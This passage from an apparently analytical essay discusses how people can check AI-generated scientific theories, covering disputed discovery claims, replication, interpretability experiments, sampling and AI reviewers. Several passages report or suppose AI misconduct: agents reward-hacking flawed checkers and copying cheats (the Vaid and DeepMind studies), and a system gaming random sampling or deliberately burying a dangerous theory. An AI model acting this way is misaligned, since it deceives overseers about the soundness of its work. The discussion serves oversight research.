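Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined 43 claimed compounds, two more than the headline figure, and concluded that none was new. One problem was that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share positions at random, and many of the claimed compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

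The A-Lab used one program to identify the compounds in each product and a second to check the result by fitting the expected crystal structure to the X-ray data in more detail. But both programs worked from the predicted, ordered structures and neither properly tested disordered alternatives, so their agreement was weak evidence against disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that its aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the data to a higher standard.

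Leeman and colleagues needed only the published measurements, which they reanalysed. They could therefore find errors of interpretation but not, for example, a mislabelled sample. They also questioned whether the materials were new. Repeating the synthesis could not have settled that, because another laboratory following the same recipe might have made exactly the same powder and reported a success.

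### The disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery by Claude in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, first attracted attention as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One described a known enzyme, from viruses that infect bacteria, beside a partner gene and a long row of repeats.

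Anthropic's scientists then showed that infected bacteria copied the repeats into distinct short RNA molecules. So the repeats probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* is a technical report with six authors, all of whom work at Anthropic, so the system's developer also tested its finding in the laboratory.

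Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, called the find "essentially the same" as work his team had not yet published. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists could not see them.

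Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but told CNN that the search probably involved more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic reports that its scientists directed the analysis in a later phase, but that the search itself ran without human intervention. The disagreement is unresolved, partly because outsiders cannot yet compare the unpublished Copenhagen work with Anthropic's.

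Where the findings came from determines whether the two reports count as one discovery or two. As an illustration, suppose the odds that the enzyme, the partner gene and the repeats form a single working system start at 1 to 19, and each independent discovery multiplies them by 16. Two discoveries would make the claim 93% likely. If Claude learned of the pattern from the Copenhagen drafts, there was only one discovery, and the claim is 46% likely.

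Whether Claude found the pattern unaided or with a hint matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust its next search, because finding it unaided shows an ability that finding it with a hint does not. It matters less for whether the repeats exist, since biologists can look for them in the DNA sequences, and it doesn't affect the RNA measurements.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude made the find unaided. The agents' transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and noticing the repeats, and the researchers link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it more likely that Claude saw the pattern in the data, but it can't rule out that something in its training made this enzyme seem worth a closer look. People could search the database Adam used and confirm that six known results were missing, but nobody can search a language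 model's weights for a draft dissertation in the same way. An outside auditor could instead search the training data, or rerun the agents with a model whose training ended before Mestre wrote the drafts.

Both groups used Claude. If it wrote the same faulty analysis for each, their agreement would partly reflect a shared mistake, even if Anthropic is right about the training data.

Researchers can test an AI system against a laboratory result that has not been published, but the test is not independent if clues to the result are already in print. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked an AI system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A laboratory had already found the answer but not published it, and the system's top hypothesis matched. *New Scientist* later reported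 that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer.

### How often does anyone else check?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often other laboratories test laws proposed by machines. Replication is rare in fields where people have counted it. Makel and colleagues, for example, estimated that about 1% of psychology papers were replications.

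More often, the team that finds a formula also tests it. Weng, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Simple descriptor derived from symbolic regression accelerating the discovery of new perovskite catalysts*, found a formula for how well perovskites speed up the release of oxygen from water. They then made five new perovskites, and four were among the most active known. This is much better evidence than a good fit to old data, but the same people chose the formula, the compounds and the measurements.

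Developers can also pay outside laboratories to run tests. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested proteins that Claude had designed to attach to 15 targets. They found working designs for 14. The companies had their own laboratories, so a fault in Anthropic's would not have affected the results. But Anthropic chose the targets and published the results, and readers cannot know whether it would have published a failure.

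### Automating replication

Robots and AI agents could make replication cheaper. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used the robot Eve to test published claims. Software extracted claims about how drugs change gene activity from 12,260 papers on breast cancer, and the researchers selected 74 to test. Two teams ran the experiments on two types of cancer cell. They found significant evidence that 43 claims were repeatable under the same conditions, but only 22 also held across teams or cell types. Both teams used Eve, so a fault in the robot could have distorted both sets of results.

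AI agents can already repeat research that takes place on computers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks based on 100 papers about machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent has an hour and part of one powerful chip to reproduce a graph of results that has been removed from a paper. If the original experiment was too large, the agent has to design a smaller version that tests the same claim.

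Reproducing a paper's results from its description is more demanding than rerunning the original code, which is all that some benchmarks require. An agent that writes its own program can expose details missing from the description and results that depended on a bug in the original code. For a machine learning paper, retraining a model is also a new experiment. But if a paper analyses measurements of cells or stars, an agent that reuses those measurements can't discover that the instrument was faulty.

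Falck and colleagues used the tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs OpenAI's coding agent. Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific papers held back from training. Another AI judge, also based on GPT-5.5, gave the scores, and the researchers checked its judgements against 117 rankings by human experts.

The scoring measures how well an agent reproduces a result, not whether the result is true. The judge sees the original graph and marks each attempt on five criteria: the design of the experiment, the use of computing time, the agent's honesty, how closely the new graph matches the original, and how well the attempt supports the paper's claim. An agent that carefully showed a famous result to be wrong could lose marks on the last two.

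Training on such scores could therefore make agents too ready to confirm what they read. Suppose an agent confirms 80% of true claims but also 40% of false ones. Its confirmation only doubles the odds that a claim is true. Of the laws that had already passed one test, 46% are true. That share would rise to 63% among those the agent also confirmed, compared with 93% among those that passed a good independent test. Developers could reduce this bias by including papers whose results are known to be false and rewarding agents for failing to reproduce them.

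## Do people notice errors in models they can read?

Independent tests take time and money, so people usually check a machine-made theory first by reading it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) calls interpretable models "vital for finding errors in scientific research" because they let scientists see why a prediction went wrong. Researchers can test by experiment whether readers actually find the errors.

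Such experiments can measure understanding, confidence, agreement and error detection, which are easy to confuse. A doctor understands the drip formula, 3x/(8 − x), if she reads it and works out that a rate of 4 gives a level of 3. She is confident in it if she would bet on its predictions, and she agrees with it if she uses it to set a patient's drip. She detects an error only if she notices that the formula cannot be right at a rate of 9, where it gives a negative level. A readable formula could increase understanding, confidence and agreement without helping anyone detect errors.

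### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which appeared in its final form in 2021, measured these outcomes separately. They ran four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model to help them. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, but the simplest model used only two:

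price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One group saw this formula, and another saw only its predictions. Two more groups had a model that used all eight facts, visible to one group and hidden from the other. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so almost any difference between these four groups had to come from how they saw the model. A fifth group had no model.

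After practising on ten apartments, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models priced it at about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

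The table gives the results of the first experiment, with 1,250 people.

| Outcome | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 with the visible two-fact formula, $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups |
| Confidence | Rating of whether the model was right, from 1 to 5 | 0.25 higher with the visible two-fact formula than with the hidden eight-fact model |
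| Agreement | Average distance from the model's prediction on ordinary apartments | $155,000 with the visible two-fact formula, $151,000 with the hidden eight-fact model |
| Error detection | Average distance from the model's prediction on the three-bathroom apartment | About $37,000 smaller when people could see the model's workings |

Seeing the formula clearly improved people's understanding of the model. It did not bring their estimates closer to the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to copy those predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula corrected the model less. That result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), but the effect is small. The $37,000 difference, derived from the published analysis of variance, is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and seeing the formula explained only about 1% of the variation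 between people.

Agreement and error detection are both measured here by the distance between a person's estimate and the model's, so the meaning of that distance depends on whether the model is right. Someone who subtracted $200,000 from every prediction would appear to detect the error on the three-bathroom apartment, but would be less accurate than the model on ordinary apartments. Moving away from a bad prediction also doesn't prove that a person knew what was wrong with it.

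The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-fact formula gave a price of $1.19 million. People with no model priced it most accurately, and those who could see a model's workings priced it least accurately.

A second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States. The results were much the same, except that the difference in confidence nearly disappeared and the difference in error detection was larger, at about a third of a standard deviation.

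### Why did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting it?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who saw the formula suffered from information overload, and may have missed how strange the apartment was because there were so many numbers on the screen. The guessing step may have made this worse. People who saw the formula correctly guessed that the model would give a high price, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. Those who didn't see it wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower.

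In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. On average, they moved their estimates a little more than halfway towards the model's predictions. This time, people who saw the model's workings corrected its errors as well as everyone else did.

The fourth experiment had 800 participants, no guessing step, and only the two-fact model. Some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The final version of the paper (2021) gives the average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

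| What people saw | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible formula, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden formula, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible formula, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden formula, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, seeing the formula raised people's estimates by about $110,000, even though they had no earlier guess on the screen to influence them. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment, and the remaining $50,000 difference for the smaller one could be due to chance. This fits the overload explanation. If seeing where the price came from had persuaded people, it should have persuaded them after the warning too. But the researchers did not record what participants looked at or thought about, so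 inattention is an inference.

The warning helped, but people still priced the larger apartment at $1.27 million on average, about twice what the real two-bathroom apartment of similar size had sold for. Somebody also has to know which cases need a warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual inputs. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone asks to see it.

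### From apartments to equations

The formula slightly hindered the participants who used it, but they were lay people judging apartments one at a time in a short online task, and the model was a simple weighted sum. A scientist who audits an equation is looking for faults in the equation itself, and the formula helped the researchers do that. They read it, noticed that it greatly overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartments around that fault. They write that a black box would have made this kind of analysis harder.

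The result therefore applies more directly to a forecaster who uses the monsoon equation every day than to a physicist who reviews it before anyone uses it. Experts can also miss errors. Schwartz at first overlooked the wrong formula in Claude's draft because it looked natural. The 2021 paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them. One of those tools fits models that add up separate curves, the same kind of model that exposed the asthma error.

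Research on how people read formulas has mostly measured understanding. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) had people write out and rate mathematical expressions, and they found long and nested ones harder to interpret. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned answers to a survey about formulas into a readability score, which it used to guide symbolic regression. A formula chosen this way should be easier to follow, but neither study tested whether people notice when a formula is wrong.

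### Experts checking AI-generated research

Experts find errors when they read closely. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a test in which AI systems attempted problems from mathematicians' own research, and two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs. Excluding the weakest system left 16 proofs, and the referees found 24 distinct errors in 13 of them. This is good evidence for legibility, since nobody could have located those errors from an answer of "true" or "false" alone. The test doesn't measure how many errors the referees missed.

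In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Each error misreported the underlying code or records. Eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to find the errors. The four who had only the paper and the code averaged 0.25 errors each, or one in total. The other four also had the full research records and an AI assistant that could search them, and averaged 3.5 each.

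Even with help, people found only about a tenth of the planted errors. The groups were tiny, and they differed in both the records and the assistant, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. The test also suited an assistant that could compare claims with records, which is different from judging whether the science makes sense. Of the 33 problems the assisted group reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with one of 21 in the other group. The rest could be false alarms or real, unplanted flaws.

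Some errors are not visible in the text, however readable it is. Queen and colleagues also asked AI auditors to find the 25 falsified claims in a set of 50. The best auditor scored 0.97 with the research records and 0.27 with only the report, on a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of accusations that were right.

Confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the paper's authors checked 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and rejected three, where the judge had faulted a proof for omitting a case that the theorem did not require. Similarly, a participant in Queen and colleagues' study used a figure in the paper to show that the assistant had wrongly reported a numerical error, and the assistant withdrew the claim. Like the warning about the apartment,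 these flags directed people's attention to the right place, but here people also knew enough to reject the false ones.

Close reading is less useful when the problem is the choice between sound analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics made 120 judgements on 40 analyses by AI agents, without knowing that AI had produced them. They judged analyses that supported opposite answers to the same question to be free of major errors. They also agreed only weakly (0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so one reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an analysis is sound. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also corrected some of its reviewers' assessments, and recommends keeping assessments open to revision.

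Experts can also be too optimistic about a hypothesis they understand well. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a project on language models, written by either an expert or an AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored their effectiveness out of ten, both as proposals and as finished projects.

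| Source of idea | Effectiveness as a proposal | Effectiveness after the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human expert | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Ratings of the AI's ideas dropped significantly more than ratings of the human ones, although the final difference between the two could be due to chance. The AI's ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so ratings of a newer system's ideas might drop less. But the reviewers had overrated the AI's proposals even though they could read every word, and correcting those ratings took about 100 hours of work on each proposal.

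### A decisive experiment with scientists

A version of the apartment experiment with scientists and equations would answer the question more directly. Researchers could give pharmacologists models of how drugs behave, half of them faulty. One group would see the formulas. A second could enter any input and read the output without seeing the formulas. A third would see the formulas and a reminder to check known limits and inputs outside the data. Since the models' predictions are the same for all three groups, any difference in the results must come from the formulas or the reminder.

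The faults in the test set should be chosen carefully. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that someone can catch a flipped sign by checking the algebra, without understanding the physics. It recommends errors that are consistent with the rest of the work but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside its domain. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 planted errors, cautions that planted errors may differ from natural ones. The set should therefore include formulas that real searches produced and later measurements refuted.

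The pharmacologists should not know how many models are faulty, because people who know there is an error search differently from people deciding whether to trust a result. There also have to be enough faulty models that someone who trusts them all will often be wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) explains that when an AI is nearly always right, people who believe everything it tells them look like good judges.

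The researchers could measure understanding by asking each pharmacologist what the model would predict for a new dose. They could measure confidence by asking how likely the model is to be sound, and agreement by asking whether the pharmacologist would use it to treat a particular patient. Pharmacologists would be counted as detecting an error only if they named the fault. If those who saw the formulas were more confident but named no more faults, reading the formulas would have given them unwarranted trust.

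The score also has to include false alarms. Suppose one pharmacologist rejects eight of ten faulty models and six of ten sound ones, while another rejects six of the faulty models and one of the sound ones. The first catches more errors but judges only 12 of the 20 models correctly, compared with 15 for the second.

Such a study would need far more people than Queen and colleagues had. If each person judged one faulty model, and 30% of pharmacologists could find the fault without the formula and 50% with it, the study would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

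## Can people check theories as fast as machines produce them?

A reviewer who can find the fault in a formula still needs time to check each new one, and AI systems now produce results faster than experts can read them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics on 6 October 2026, after giving its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

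One of the papers runs to 199 pages, which would take an expert 25 working days at an hour a page. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that within two days OpenAI had revised more than a dozen papers and removed three over a sign error. About 42% of the papers came with a version that a proof checker can verify, which removes much of the bottleneck in mathematics. Proof checkers help much less in the natural sciences, which, as Cornelio and colleagues point out, have no agreed set of axioms.

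Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data, is a better guide to the workload there. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours in which the system reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Each run produces three or four discoveries, each containing about 25 claims drawn from eight or nine separate analyses or literature searches. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis. If checking each analysis or search took as long, an expert would need 48 to 72 hours to check the discoveries from one run.

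Suppose a system produces 1,000 theories a day and an expert can check one in two hours. Checking a day's theories would take 2,000 hours, or 250 people working eight hours each. Ten reviewers could check 40 theories a day, leaving 960 unchecked. If the laboratory doubled its computing power and the system's output also doubled, it would need 500 people.

Two hours is probably optimistic. Schwartz took hours to confirm that one formula in Claude's draft was wrong. Experts are also expensive. Falck and colleagues paid researchers £150, plus bonuses, for each ranking of three or six attempts to replicate a graph.

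### Where Kosmos went wrong

How much checking a system needs depends on how often it is wrong, and about what. Mitchener and colleagues gave outside experts 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. Without seeing the code or papers behind each statement, the experts ran their own analysis or searched the literature, then marked the statement as supported or refuted. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

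| Basis of the statement | Checked | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

Another Kosmos run shows the difference between data and interpretation. Kosmos found that in ageing mice, certain genes become less active in a group of vulnerable brain cells. This is a statement about data, and the researchers found the same pattern in another research group's measurements. Kosmos then proposed that the change makes the cells display a chemical signal that prompts immune cells to remove them. This is an interpretation, because the data included gene activity but not the signal.

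Interpretation was the weakest part of Kosmos's output, and theories consist largely of interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues think the system tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones. But the sample included only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy of Kosmos's interpretations could plausibly be from 36% to 77%. Kosmos dates from November 2025, and newer systems may do better.

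### What a random sample can establish

Reviewers who can't check every theory can check a random sample. If 5% of a system's theories are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones are all right is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If reviewers check 59 theories and find no errors, they can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the theories are wrong. At two hours per theory, this takes 118 hours, or about a day for 15 people. A sample of 59 would also be enough for a million theories, because the calculation doesn't depend on the total.

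A stricter standard requires a larger sample. Reviewers must check 299 theories without finding an error to show that fewer than 1% are wrong, and 2,995 to show that fewer than 0.1% are, which is three days' entire output. Sampling also estimates how many theories are wrong without identifying the wrong ones outside the sample. If Kosmos's overall error rate of about 21% applied to the 1,000 theories, reviewers would find about 12 wrong ones in the sample of 59. They could estimate that nearly 200 of the rest were also wrong, but they wouldn't know which.

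The calculation also assumes reviewers catch every error in the theories they check. If they catch half, 59 clean results show only that fewer than about 10% of the theories are wrong. Queen and colleagues' reviewers, even with an AI assistant, found about a tenth of the errors planted in a paper. At that rate, 59 clean results would show only that fewer than half of the theories are wrong.

Rare errors are a more serious problem. Suppose 999 of the day's 1,000 theories are right and one implies that a lethal dose is safe. A sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including that theory. The reviewers will probably miss the error and correctly report that almost all the theories are sound, but a patient may still die because of it.

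Sampling fails if the system can tell which theories people will check. It could produce 900 careful theories in the fields that reviewers usually pick and 100 careless or misleading ones elsewhere, and reviewers would find nothing wrong in their samples. They can prevent this by drawing the sample at random after the system has committed to all 1,000 theories, and then checking every theory they draw. If they replace a theory that would take a week to test with an easier one, the sample no longer covers theories that are hard to test, and the system could identify those without predicting the draw.

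### Automatic tests

A program can apply the same tests to every theory, such as whether a formula has a pole in the range where it will be used or fits data not used in the search. Xie and colleagues' trials are good evidence for this approach, since their equation searches worked best overall when they used fixed numerical tests to select formulas.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 theories are sound, and a test passes all of those and 5% of the others. That leaves 240 theories, which 60 people could check in a day. The test saves less work as the system improves. If 800 theories are sound, it leaves 810, and checking them in a day would take 203 people. Reviewers could skip the reading only if the test covered everything that matters, and tests of a scientific theory rarely do.

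The main weakness is that a system can pass a test without doing what the test is for. In one Google DeepMind experiment, some agents got false proofs past a flawed checker and copied the method from one another, and most of the other agents never noticed, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore uses programs only for the first check of solutions to its collection of open mathematical problems. It records a solution when a program accepts it, but adds it to the main count only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

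### Smaller questions for a human judge

Splitting a theory into parts can also make each check shorter. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites the code or paper behind it, so an expert can check one statement without repeating the whole run. This made the audit possible, and the audit showed which kind of statement is most likely to be wrong.

But a theory can fail even if most of its parts are sound. If it depends on eight statements about data, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is only 29%. Checking the parts also misses mistakes in how they are combined, and the interpretations that combine them were the least accurate statements in the audit. It also doesn't show whether the system ran the right analyses, which Mitchener and colleagues say their evaluation did not measure.

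*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to help find the part of an answer that a person should check. The two systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose one system proposes x²/5 for the drug level at drip rate x, and its opponent objects that the formula is wrong at low rates. They can narrow the dispute to whether doubling a slow drip doubles or quadruples the level, which a doctor can measure in an afternoon. If the debaters halve the disputed part in each exchange, they can narrow a 1,024-step argument to one step in ten exchanges, so the judge's work grows far more slowly than the length of the argument.

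The best-known evidence comes from reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. People who couldn't read the story answered correctly 88% of the time after watching the debate, compared with 60% for those who saw no debate. However, the debaters could quote passages that a program had confirmed were in the story, and for a new scientific theory there is often no text that contains the answer.

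A dishonest debater may also build an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't say which step fails. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. And debate won't expose a false belief that both systems share, because neither will challenge it.

### AI reviewers

Laboratories could leave the checking to AI. Given the full research records, the best AI auditor in Queen and colleagues' study caught nearly all the falsified claims the researchers had planted. AI reviewers are also fast. Falck and colleagues allowed their AI judge ten minutes per replication attempt. At that rate, checking 1,000 theories would take 167 hours of machine time, which seven copies in parallel could finish in a day.

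A laboratory might hope to make up for one reviewer's mistakes by adding more. If each of five reviewers misses a given error 20% of the time, and they err independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But AI reviewers do not err independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They conclude that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same answer:

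effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, so a thousand AI judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make judgements, and both kinds made mistakes in the same places. The cause is unclear, but disagreement among the human raters who set the standard may be part of it.

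Reviewers could also influence one another directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could leave the test failing or report it as faulty.

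Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether a program had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These agents were writing code, not reviewing theories, so the result is only indirect evidence about reviewers. But it is a good reason not to assume that reviewers who can see each other's verdicts will err independently. Suppose that whenever the first of the five reviewers wrongly approves a theory, each of the others copies the mistake 94% of the time, as often as Vaid's agents copied the cheat. All five will then miss the error in about one in six flawed theories.

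The effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also tested an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 59 went on to cheat, even though the record marked nearly all of those cheats as rejected. A wrong theory might spread in the same way if it stayed in a database that other systems read, even if it was marked as rejected.

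Some of this influence seems avoidable. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Laboratories could therefore use a fresh agent for each review and hide the other verdicts until it has given its own. This would not remove the mistakes that models share because of similar training.

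To find errors that all the AI reviewers miss, people have to check some theories themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the reviewers are and which mistakes they share. People can also check a random sample of 59 theories that every AI reviewer approved. Any errors they find are ones that all the reviewers missed.

### Checking only what people rely on

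Nobody needs to check all 1,000 theories, because a wrong theory that nobody uses does little harm. Scientists have never checked most published claims either. If people rely on 50 of the day's theories, checking those takes 100 hours of work, which needs 13 people that day instead of 250. Or the 250 people could spend a total of 40 hours on each of the 50, long enough for a simple experiment.

In October, within days of OpenAI's release, outsiders reran the computer check of its most celebrated result, a 199-page proof that limits where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero. Anthropic's search for enzymes depended on ranking, since the agents wrote up only a few of their candidates for people to read.

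To rank theories by their consequences, someone has to know what those consequences are. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably tell whether one of Kosmos's claims is accurate, new and important, so experts have to spend a lot of time finding the valuable ones. If the AI does the ranking, it also decides what people will read. A theory with a dangerous mistake could be ranked 900th and go unread, either because the AI misjudged it or because it deliberately ranked it low.

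People may also rely on a theory without deciding to. One of OpenAI's papers proves that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. Anyone who uses the theorem relies on all three papers. Anyone who used the Scientist AI's probabilities would rely on every theory it gives any weight, because the probabilities average over all of them. Rejecting an option can also mean relying on a theory, for example when a company drops a drug because a formula predicts that it won't work.

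AI agents may act on one another's theories before any person sees them. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient, and that agents could come to interact with one another more than people do. Checking only the theories people rely on therefore works best where somebody controls when a theory comes into use. A hospital could require an expert to check a formula, and every result it depends on, before it is used to set a dose. The hospital would then need a record of those results, which is easier to keep while the system is producing theories than to reconstruct afterwards.

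Even unused theories can be worth reading, because people learn from them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. People lose that benefit when they leave a theory unread, unless they are content to let AI do the understanding as well.

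## How does a machine-checked proof compare with an empirical theory?

Mathematicians can be sure that a proof nobody has read is correct, provided a computer has checked it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, and reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accepted it, though nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he was "more confident that this proof is correct than any proof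 I have ever encountered".

However well an empirical theory does in tests, it can't justify as much confidence as a machine-checked proof. But a proof establishes only its formal statement, which often differs slightly from what people want to know.

### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was not formal, and after years of checking, referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. A team led by Hales finished a formal proof in 2014.

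Formal proofs have so many steps that people leave the checking to a program such as Lean, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof, written in a language that defines every symbol exactly. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the short example of a proof that 2·sum(n) = n·(n + 1) for every n, where sum(n) is the total of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The definition sets sum(0) to 0 and sum(n + 1) to (n + 1) + sum(n). The proof first shows that the equation holds for 0, where both sides are 0, and then that if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1.

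| Expression | Why it equals the line above |
|---|---|
| 2·sum(n + 1) | – |
| 2·((n + 1) + sum(n)) | Definition of sum |
| 2·(n + 1) + 2·sum(n) | Multiplying out the bracket |
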